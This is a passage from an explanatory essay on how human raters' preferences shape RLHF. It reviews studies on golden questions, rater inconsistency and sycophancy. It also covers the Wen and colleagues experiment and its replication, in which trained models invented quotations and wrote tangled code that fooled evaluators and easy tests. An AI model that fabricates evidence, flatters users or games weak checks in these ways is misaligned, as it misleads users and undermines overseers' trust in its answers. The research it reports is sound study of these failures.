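Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of collecting ratings, as when a developer wants independent evidence but removes raters who disagree with its staff. Coyne also criticises instructions that leave the role open, such as InstructGPT's, which didn't make clear whether raters should apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. He suspects that such instructions partly explain why raters often disagree. His main recommendation is to split the rating into separate dimensions and match each to a role. For health answers, a developer could ask clinicians whether the claims are true and a cross-section of users whether the tone is right,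 instead of asking one person which answer she prefers.

Even for questions of fact, agreement among raters is a good sign only when each rater is likely to be right. Coyne cites Condorcet's jury theorem: if independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is even more likely to be right. If each of 101 raters picks the accurate answer 55% of the time, the majority picks it about 84% of the time. But if persuasive writing lowers each rater's chance to 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that figure further.

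### Golden questions and bonuses

A more direct check is the golden question, a comparison with a known answer that the developer hides among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study it in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, using the principal-agent model from economics, in which a principal (here, the developer) pays an agent (the rater) for effort that the principal can't observe.

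In a simple model, the rater chooses an effort level θ between 0 and 1. She judges each comparison carefully with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. The developer estimates θ from her votes on n golden questions and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a test. The rater knows these terms and chooses the effort level that best balances her expected pay against the trouble of working carefully.

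If a rater's effort were fixed, a few dozen golden questions would usually be enough to tell whether she deserved the bonus, because the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of questions, n. But a rater who responds to incentives can ease off, at little risk, once a better test makes her almost certain to pass. To keep her at the intended effort, the developer has to set the threshold close to it, so luck still affects whether she passes. Liu and colleagues prove that, even under the best design, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). By that formula, going from 25 golden questions to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

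A rough calculation shows where the formula comes from. With n questions, the estimate of θ is typically off by about 1/√n. Suppose the intended effort is x times that error above the threshold. Extra effort then raises the chance of passing at a rate of about √n × φ(x), where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The rater will stay at this effort only if that rate times the value of the bonus equals the burden of working slightly harder, which doesn't depend on n. So φ(x) has to shrink like 1/√n, which means x grows only like √(log n). The chance of failing through bad luck is about φ(x)/x, or 1/√(n log n) up to a constant.

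In theory, golden questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary comparisons. To find such questions cheaply, Liu and colleagues pick the pairs for which an existing reward model's predictions are most certain. On most of six preference datasets, the model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. They then tested golden questions with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Participants who got every golden question right were more accurate on the other comparisons than those who missed at least one. That gap was wider for disguised golden questions than for obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Disguised questions were therefore better at separating careful raters from careless ones, but this doesn't show that they make anyone more careful.

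A careful rater may still be inaccurate. In this model, a fully committed rater votes as the population would, so the standard is what people prefer. If the reward model has learned that raters like confident answers, it may be most certain about the pairs where raters choose based on confidence. A doctor who picks the modest vitamin C answer would then fail the golden question. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the final set, which would catch such cases if the experts checked the facts. The simple version of the model also assumes that careless raters choose at random. But a hurried rater who always picks the more confident answer passes every golden question on which that answer is right. To catch her, a developer would need pairs in which the false answer is better written.

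Bonuses may also fail to improve accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. They told half the participants that the most accurate 10% would earn £0.75 on top of the £1.95 fee, but the offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

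The bonus averaged 7.5 pence per participant, about 4% of the fee, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been too small or seemed out of reach. Another explanation they offer is that people were already doing their best at a difficult task. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. If difficulty was the obstacle, training participants would have helped more than offering them a bonus. Some of the earlier studies that Beck and colleagues cite found that performance pay increased engagement, while others found no effect.

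Another part of the experiment supports the idea that extra work discourages people from flagging errors. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no worse. A rating task that requires a written justification for every claim marked false might have a similar effect.

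Time spent on the task was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, but slower participants were more accurate once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other factors. Participants also had everything they needed to check a figure on the screen, and they never had to choose between a true answer and a better-written one. A rater who has to search for medical trials might gain more from extra time.

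### Ratings without a settled preference

Golden questions and agreement scores both assume that an attentive rater has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position*, citing decades of survey research in which people gave answers on matters they had no opinion about. They examined two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same person had rated similar or identical material more than once. One PRISM rater scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of the matched pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms, though many of the pairs were similar rather than identical.

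In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters judged content to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average, a systematic difference that averaging wouldn't remove. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That figure comes from small groups of raters, in which losing a few people can easily change the majority. It also concerns harm, so it doesn't show how often unstable ratings change which answer counts as more accurate. The researchers leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

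The finding matters for persuasion because a rater with no view on vitamin C is likely to go by tone, length or which answer comes first. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that people with clear reasons for a choice probably have stable preferences, so the problem should be worst where raters can't judge the substance. Developers can't easily screen for inconsistent raters, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the variation in consistency. They would have to repeat some questions and compare the answers.

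Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest a further cause: the same person may judge differently when she is stressed or exhausted. They call this a rater state shift, and a rater state confound if it changes the recorded vote. If s stands for the rater's state, the share of votes for answer B is the average, over all the states in which people worked, of

σ(r(B | s) − r(A | s))

Suppose rested raters pick the warmer of two answers 50% of the time and exhausted raters pick it 62% of the time. If exhausted raters cast a quarter of the votes, the warmer answer gets 53% of all votes. This is the same small shift that training amplified in the earlier example of a shared bias.

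Those numbers are invented, since the proposal is a hypothesis without data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that workers might carry strain over from labelling violent or abusive material to ranking ordinary answers, or that the ranking itself might expose them to distressing content. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and much less comes from preference ranking. Public datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier in the day.

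They propose looking instead for traces in finished models, in particular an unusually fast and intense style of emotional validation. Finding that style wouldn't show that raters' stress caused it, because users' clicks or a developer's own instructions could also produce it. A stronger test would assign raters at random to different workloads and compare their votes on the same pairs of responses.

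### Do professional habits carry over?

Raters also bring habits from earlier careers. Press officers succeed by getting coverage and marketers by getting clicks and sales, while journalists need both readers and accurate stories. Clinicians can harm patients by sounding too sure, and researchers have to defend their claims against reviewers and rivals. If these habits carry over into rating, press officers and marketers might give more credit for appeal, and clinicians and researchers more for caution. In the worked example, the reward for style would then be above 0.8 among the press officers and marketers and below 0.8 among the clinicians and researchers.

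Some raters come from the media, including Katya and Victoria. Mint describes another, Katie Williams, who had worked in news and social-media marketing before Mercor hired her to caption videos and rate AI-generated ones. But this kind of reporting doesn't show which responses these raters prefer.

There are also reasons to expect a small effect, or even the opposite one. Journalists check facts as part of their job, and may do it faster than a clinician rating an answer outside her specialty. Researchers have career reasons to oversell their own findings. Raters' habits also matter less when their instructions are specific. On her second project, Katya had to assess how well a chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate, so she had to pay attention to tone whatever her background.

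Evidence that press offices exaggerate research would not settle whether raters favour exaggerated answers. A press officer's employer benefits from attention, but a rater gains nothing if readers believe an exaggerated claim about vitamin C. People who write hype for a living may also be quick to recognise it in a chatbot's answer.

The experiments on rating conditions leave the hypothesis untested. Beck and colleagues compared participants by age, sex, ethnicity and attitude to AI, but not by occupation. A direct test would recruit press officers, marketers, journalists, researchers and clinicians and show them all the same pairs of answers. Each answer would be accurate or inaccurate, and persuasive or plain, with fact-checkers confirming that the persuasive versions added no claims. The researchers could then estimate two numbers for each occupation:

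log-odds of picking B over A = a × (accuracy of B − accuracy of A) + s × (persuasiveness of B − persuasiveness of A)

Here a is the weight the group gives to accuracy and s is the weight it gives to persuasive style. If the hypothesis is right, s is larger relative to a among press officers and marketers than among researchers and clinicians. The test would need about 1,500 independent votes per group to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a group that picks the persuasive but false answer 60% of the time from one that picks it 55% of the time. Votes by the same person are correlated, so the real number would be higher.

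Researchers can randomly assign raters' incentives, though not their careers. Within each occupation, a study could pay some raters per task and others by the hour. It could also tell some that the developer values return visits and others that specialists will review their choices. Each rater would also take a short quiz on the facts behind the answers. If clinicians chose accurate answers more often than marketers, but the gap disappeared among people with the same quiz scores, knowledge rather than professional habit would explain the gap.

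## What raters choose when style and accuracy are separated

Votes alone don't show why a rater picked the cheerful, false answer about vitamin C. She may have noticed the error and liked the answer anyway, or she may have wanted the true answer and not known which one it was. Suppose 30% of raters notice the error and 20% of those raters still choose the false answer, while 70% of the raters who miss the error choose it. The false answer then gets 55% of the votes. It would get the same share if every rater noticed the error and 55% chose the false answer anyway.

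A reward model would learn the same preference from either group of raters, but the remedies differ. If a fact-checker told all the raters which answer was false, the share choosing it would fall to 20% in the group where most had missed the error, assuming they then behaved like those who had noticed it. The share would stay at 55% in the group that didn't mind the error. More time, better tools or more expert raters help only with errors that people miss.

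### Assertive wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how the tone of an answer affects which errors people catch. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the models to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two other instructions asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline version had no style instruction. One group of crowd workers scored the overall quality of 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. The researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

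| Instruction to the model | Answers crowd workers marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| none | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures exclude answers in which the model refused the request. Crowd workers marked errors in more than half as many cautious answers as the researchers did, but in only about one-eleventh as many assertive ones. Complex language had no comparable effect. Crowd workers marked errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, and the researchers also found fewer errors in the complex answers.

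The crowd workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to check both answers for seven kinds of error.

The error rates the researchers found are less certain than those the crowd workers found. The researchers checked 300 answers for each kind of error. If they divided these evenly, they checked about 60 per instruction, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about seven answers. They also knew what they were testing, and concede that their judgments weren't strictly unbiased. Because the models wrote a new answer for each instruction, the answers differed in content as well as tone. The cautious ones tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Rewording a single answer without changing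 its claims would better isolate the effect of tone.

Still, the result shows how a rater could reward style without valuing it. If assertive wording makes a false claim look true, a rater who cares only about truth will choose the assertive answer.

Answers rated more assertive also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity, and the cautious answers scored worst. But good answers may seem more assertive because they are good, and the instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which would lower scores even if raters had no objection to caution. The assertiveness ratings are also ambiguous because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, under the heading "Persuasiveness". A high rating could mean that the wording was forceful or that the rater found the answer convincing, and people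 would be expected to give convincing answers high scores for quality.

### How much factual errors lower a score

In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues examined how much overall scores reflect ten kinds of error. One group of crowd workers marked errors in 900 answers, and another group scored the same answers by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the request lowered it much less.

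That could equally mean that the scorers didn't mind factual errors or that they didn't notice them. Crowd workers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), as one would expect if factual errors are harder to spot.

The people who marked errors also gave each answer an overall score, and these scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error than scores from people who hadn't been looking for errors. This suggests that raters count errors against an answer once they look for them. But part of the difference is probably an artefact, because the same people supplied the marks and the scores, so anyone who wrongly thought an answer was false would also have scored it lower.

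Raters' overall opinion of an answer can also affect how they judge its accuracy. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different request. Crowd workers marked these as factually wrong more often, even though being off topic doesn't make a claim false. They seem to have disliked the answers first and then found fault with the facts.

The mix of requests also limits how much accuracy can matter. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked a sample of 50 items from people's conversations with language models and found that only 12 responses made factual claims. Most of the rest gave recommendations, dealt with emotional matters or discussed politics and morals in general terms. A low weight for factuality across a whole preference dataset may therefore partly reflect what people ask about.

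Nine of those 12 responses contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book attributed to a real author, and someone who cares a good deal about accuracy could easily miss them. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Twelve responses are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Reasons given by experts and crowd workers

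If raters mainly fail to detect errors, people who know the subject should pay more attention to accuracy. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues recruited 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. Each expert read two long answers to a question from Reddit, chose the better one and wrote a paragraph explaining why. The researchers compared 50 of these explanations, all from pairs that included a GPT-3 answer, with 50 that crowd workers had written while rating WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions using documents from the web.

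Experts mentioned factuality in 36 of their explanations and crowd workers in 20. Completeness was the deciding factor for experts 12 times and for crowd workers 6 times. Crowd workers more often based their choice on whether an answer was concise and gave specific details, which a person can judge without knowing the field. Both groups named ease of understanding as the deciding factor more often than anything else.

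The experts' comments show how their knowledge helped. One expert rejected an answer about blood clots because it wrongly implied that blood thinners break clots down. The crowd workers mostly checked whether the documents they had supported a claim, and those documents covered only part of each answer.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The groups judged different questions and different models, and the experts had to write an explanation while the crowd workers could skip it. The experts' explanations were about three times as long, which left more room to mention factuality or anything else. The gap between 36 and 20 therefore probably overstates how much more the experts noticed or cared about facts.

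The experts were attentive despite low pay. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question for $3.25, or $6.50 to $13 an hour, which is less than even GlobalLogic's lowest-paid raters earned. They did have a flat fee and no apparent time limit. They disagreed with one another, most of all in economics, because they gave different weight to qualities like completeness and clarity. Hiring experts makes factual errors easier to catch but doesn't produce a single standard for a good answer.

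### Do raters dislike hedging?

Penalising uncertainty can be a reasonable way to guess which answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models' answers were wrong 64.0% of the time when they included a hedge such as "I think" and 40.2% of the time when they didn't. A rater who couldn't check the answers would do better than chance by always choosing the unhedged one, if the pattern holds for two answers to the same question. It might not, since models may hedge mostly on hard questions.

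Confident answers started out more accurate here, unlike the persuasive answers in the earlier worked example, so a reward for confidence would initially favour accuracy too. But the lack of a hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is right, because 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. That evidence would get weaker if training on such votes taught a model to stop hedging whether or not it was right.

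People respond to hedges as warnings. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a task that people did with an AI system. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the messages that were wrong, people accepted 34% of these messages instead of 59%. Their acceptance of correct messages hardly changed.

The system was worse at placing hedges itself, and only 69% of its hedges fell on errors. When it hedged a correct message, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. The differences between using the system's own hedges and using none weren't statistically significant, so the size of that drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, a model that hedges correct claims makes people reject good information, and a rater would have a sound reason to mark it down. However, the experiment measured only acceptance, and someone can decline to act on a hedged claim but still prefer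 an answer that includes the hedge.

In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants evaluated information with AI advice in several rhetorical styles, and their preferences didn't fit a simple taste for authority. A style labelled "Oracle" helped them reach the correct answer, but they didn't prefer it to the more contemplative styles. Their favourite style offered an alternative framing, and deliberately misleading advice was among the least popular. Participants were using the advice to make their own decisions, which may make people more tolerant of nuance than a rater who only compares two answers.

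The low scores for cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment don't establish that raters dislike honest uncertainty, because those answers were written under an instruction to sound defensive and unfamiliar with the topic. An answer can be cautious without sounding that way, for example by saying that vitamin C probably won't prevent colds and explaining how good the evidence is.

### Length and formatting

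In Hosking and colleagues' data, longer answers got higher scores until they became repetitive. But Xu and colleagues' crowd workers often chose an answer because it was concise. The two findings are compatible if people like additional information and dislike padding.

The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) treated density and numerous references as signs of an answer's quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. The density also made them miss contradictions and factual errors. This evidence is qualitative, so it shows how a long answer can mislead a reader but doesn't measure how much length affects votes.

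Length is also hard to separate from completeness, which the experts valued. A longer answer about vitamin C might include the finding that it slightly shortens colds, and a rater who prefers the answer for that reason is rewarding the added information. To isolate length, researchers would have to pad an answer without adding information and see whether it gained votes.

Formatting needs a similar test, with the same words presented both as plain paragraphs and as a list with headings. Hosking and colleagues' formatting category doesn't provide one, because it covers answers that ignore the format or length the user asked for.

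Correcting for one of these features can also make another worse. For example, Lamparth and colleagues' penalty for length made a model's answers more confident.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used 23 features of answers to predict which ones crowd workers preferred. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowd workers' choices, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on every feature, including how truthful, authoritative, engaging and persuasive they were, and how well they matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these comparisons predicted the workers' choice correctly for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing, about as good as a large reward model trained on the same data.

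With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though sounding authoritative was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped. GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, so any errors it missed would add noise to the measure and probably make truthfulness look less important to raters than it was.

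Training could enlarge even a six-point advantage. With β at 0.5, it would multiply the odds of an agreeing answer by about 1.6.

A user may be right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used a language model to judge whether each claim a user made was valid, then how far each answer agreed with it. In their checks, the model's judgments matched human ones about 92% of the time. They applied it to HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset of ratings from people in five countries.

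| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately | Only the other answer agreed inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Preferred answers were more agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gaps for inappropriate agreement were only 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the votes give little support to the idea that raters generally teach models to flatter.

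But the gaps are small partly because few pairs differ. In HH-RLHF, exactly one of the two answers agreed inappropriately in about 15% of pairs, and raters chose that answer 58% of the time. For agreement of any kind, they chose the more agreeable answer in 59% of the pairs that differed. The crowd workers behind HH-RLHF therefore hardly distinguished between deserved and undeserved agreement. The figure for inappropriate agreement was 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50%, or no preference, in Community Alignment. These percentages are not adjusted for other differences between the answers, such as how well written they were.

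Differences between the datasets suggest that the bias depends on who votes and what they are asked to do. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judged replies to their own prompts. HH-RLHF's crowd workers were asked to choose as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment was designed to capture differences in values. The datasets also differ in their questions and models, so the comparison can't show which of these factors explains the gap.

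### A convincing falsehood against a correction

Sharma and colleagues also compared true and false answers directly. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. One reply agreed with the user and gave a plausible argument, such as that filters on NASA's cameras make the sun look white. A second corrected the user and explained why, and a third corrected the user without an explanation.

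The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This mostly shows how much the reward model favoured replies that gave an argument, since the bare correction in the published example is one sentence saying that the claim "doesn't seem right to me". The explained correction usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

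Five crowd workers compared each false reply with the explained correction. They usually preferred the correction as well, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The false replies were unusually hard to beat because the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates for each one and kept the candidate that scored highest on a reward model.

Sharma and colleagues designed this experiment to test whether non-experts can tell a good argument for the truth from a good argument for a falsehood. The crowd workers had no internet access, and on difficult topics they often couldn't tell the two apart. Although the experiment comes from a paper on sycophancy, it provides little evidence about whether people enjoy being agreed with, because the workers weren't the users who believed the misconception and so the false reply didn't flatter them.

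Some evidence suggests that the reward model both lacked relevant knowledge and failed to use some of what it had. The researchers ranked the misconceptions by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. On the hardest, a reward model with similar knowledge may have been unable to recognise the false reply. But when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation, the same reward model favoured truthful replies more often. The request didn't change the model's knowledge, so its ordinary scores must have left some of that knowledge unused.

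Newer reward models have the same weakness to some degree. In Shapira and colleagues' test, answers endorsing a user's mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The test's prompts and scoring differ too much from Sharma and colleagues' to show whether reward models have improved since Claude 2.

### Designs that can tell the two explanations apart

When an experiment varies tone and records only votes, researchers can't tell whether raters missed the errors or noticed them and didn't mind. The same ambiguity affects readers' ratings of COVID-19 explanations and of scientific prose. To resolve it, researchers have to vary what raters know or what they stand to gain, and check whether their votes change.

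| Change to the experiment | If raters care little about truth | If raters can't detect errors |
|---|---|---|
| show a fact-check before the vote | votes barely move | votes shift to the accurate answer |
| have raters mark errors, then vote | they mark the error and still choose the answer | they leave the error unmarked |
| allow more time and a search engine | votes barely move | the accurate answer gains |
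| pay for choosing the accurate answer, with no way to look it up | the accurate answer gains | votes barely move |

The last row needs its restriction because a bonus might otherwise encourage people to check more. Beck and colleagues' bonus didn't improve accuracy, which is consistent with people having difficulty detecting errors, but the bonus was too small to settle the question.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) comes closest to the fact-check design. Participants read chatbot answers about gardening, maths and medicine, and rated the correct ones barely more accurate than the incorrect ones (3.77 against 3.62). When the researchers then revealed which answers were correct, trust in the wrong ones fell by 1.42 points and trust in the right ones rose by 0.45. Participants evidently wanted accurate answers but had mostly failed to recognise them.

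However, people can still prefer an answer after learning that it is wrong, even if it is hard to keep trusting it. A stricter test would have people choose between two answers, show them a fact-check and let them choose again. Even this could overstate how much they care about accuracy, because people can infer from a fact-check shown just before a vote that the researchers want them to choose the accurate answer.

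Some raters see the correct answer and don't believe it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes a user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the correct replies as propaganda. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found something similar when crowd workers judged politicians' statements that the website PolitiFact had already checked. Many of the wrong verdicts were careless or random. But for some of the statements that people most often misjudged, workers had found a fact-checking site with the correct verdict and then changed their answer to match their own opinion. More time or a search engine would not have helped these workers.

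## Training on raters' preferences: the experiments and a failed replication

Testing whether raters' preferences change a model's answers requires comparing the same model before and after training. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's wrong answers much more convincing to people but hardly changed the share of right answers. A later partial replication found that, in part of the experiment, neither the model nor the reward had enough information to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

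### The original experiment

The first task used QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

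The researchers started with two small open models, Llama-2-7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for the programs, and first trained them to imitate existing answers. They then ran reinforcement learning separately with each of three rewards. The reward for programs was the check described earlier, whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The two rewards for questions came from reward models. One was trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers and arguments, made without a time limit for an earlier study, and the other was trained on 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes.

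Wen and colleagues had evaluators judge answers to 250 reading questions and 250 programming problems. For the reading questions, they hired 35 people through Upwork, a freelancing website. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students, and they had three minutes per question with the passage on the screen. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. Both groups had passed a trial round in which the researchers dropped people who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, for example $3 instead of $1.50 on the reading questions. Many paid raters describe worse conditions than these. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

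| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions: judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| questions: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| programs: two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three runs. The false positive rates cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong answers to the same questions.

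Because correctness was nearly constant, we can work out which answers gained approval. An evaluator errs by approving a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. For programs, approval and errors both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the first reward for questions, errors rose by 15.6 points, to more than half of all judgments, but approval rose by only 6.0. This means that approved wrong answers grew by about 11 points as a share of all answers, while approved right answers shrank by about 5.

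Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained with RLHF, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the results. The evaluators also didn't try less hard with the trained model. Those judging answers to questions used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

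Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, as a control. These models got more answers right, and their false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. The larger rise therefore seems to come from the flaws in the rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### How wrong answers became convincing

The model invented evidence for its answers even before RLHF, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, it was more relevant and coherent. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with made-up quotations full of figures, including billions of dollars in benefits to the British economy. One evaluator responded, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

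The arguments also became more consistent. The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended up supporting the other, which revealed the error. The trained model kept to one option, picked real passages that seemed to support it, and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect.

The trained model's wrong programs were harder for evaluators to catch. They were more tangled, with fewer helper functions, and less likely to contain the obvious crash risks that evaluators looked for first. In one case, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the official tests, but its clear layout let an evaluator spot a missing condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%. Its evaluator struggled to follow the code and instead wrote three tests, all of which the program passed.

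The arguments about reading passages were persuasive in the ordinary sense, whereas the programs fooled people because the reward and the evaluators both relied on easy tests.

Wen and colleagues also tried a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activations. It had identified flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers deliberately trained a model to write them, but it did little better than chance here.

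### The missing stories

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll re-ran the part of the experiment that used reading questions and the Chatbot Arena reward. At first, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly during training, as in the original experiment. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B for 88.5% of the questions.

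The cause seemed to be that the code cut each story to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 can process 4,096. The three researchers asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions. It judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not.

The reward models received only the question, the two options, and the model's choice and argument, not the stories. The reward model trained on judgments of arguments had no access to the stories during that training either.

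The model therefore usually couldn't produce the right answer, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The reward model didn't penalize invented quotations as long as they sounded right. In the earlier example with four kinds of answer, accuracy stayed the same when it was not rewarded and was unrelated to style. Wen and colleagues found much the same.

To repair the experiment, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll gave the full stories to both the model and the reward model. They switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

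Some of these changes did more than fix errors. The new prompt instructed the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct and marked which quotations matched the story word for word. A model gains little from inventing quotations if the reward model can detect them, but many raters have no tool that marks false quotations.

To see how much the full stories contributed, the replication team also ran a test that kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories account for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Either the newer model or the new prompts had removed that decline, and the team didn't test which.

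The ablation doesn't show that people would have been harder to mislead, because the team ran no new human study and nobody knows how convincing the model's wrong answers were. In the original study, approval rose while correctness stayed nearly flat, and a model with accuracy near chance could produce the same result.

The repaired version has the same gap. Suppose its wrong answers became more convincing by as much as in the original, with the false positive rate rising from 46.7% to 70.2%. RLHF would still have misled people less often overall. Only 28% of the model's answers were wrong after training, compared with 51% before, so people would accept a wrong answer in about 20% of all cases instead of 24%.

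The team repaired only one of the three setups, partly because each run needed eight powerful graphics processors for about three days. For the programming task, they found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They still said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

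### The reply and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that flawed rewards were part of the design. They hadn't prompted their models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They also argued that many companies shorten inputs to save computing power, and that hiding the story imitated the situation of real raters, who don't have time to check long documents. The argument about raters' time is reasonable, since someone reading 240 words a minute gets through about a fifth of a typical QuALITY passage in three minutes.

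A rater with three minutes can at least search the passage for a name or a quotation, but a reward model without the story can't. People in the earlier study that supplied the judgments of arguments also had help, including debates and a tool that verified quotations. The original paper calls its method a standard RLHF pipeline. A table in its appendix lists the inputs, and the story isn't among them, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission or mention that the model saw shortened stories.

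The critique does not overturn the human measurements, which show that evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after training. The experiment also shows how a reward that cannot reflect the facts can make falsehoods more convincing. But it is no longer good evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, and the large increases on reading questions probably overstate the effect. The programming result has held up better, but its reward came from two easy tests, so it is stronger evidence about the danger of weak checks than about human preferences.

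Fluri, Chandna and Carroll doubt that this experiment shows much about how strongly standard training on paid raters' judgments pushes models to mislead, though they don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to do so.

### Indifference to truth

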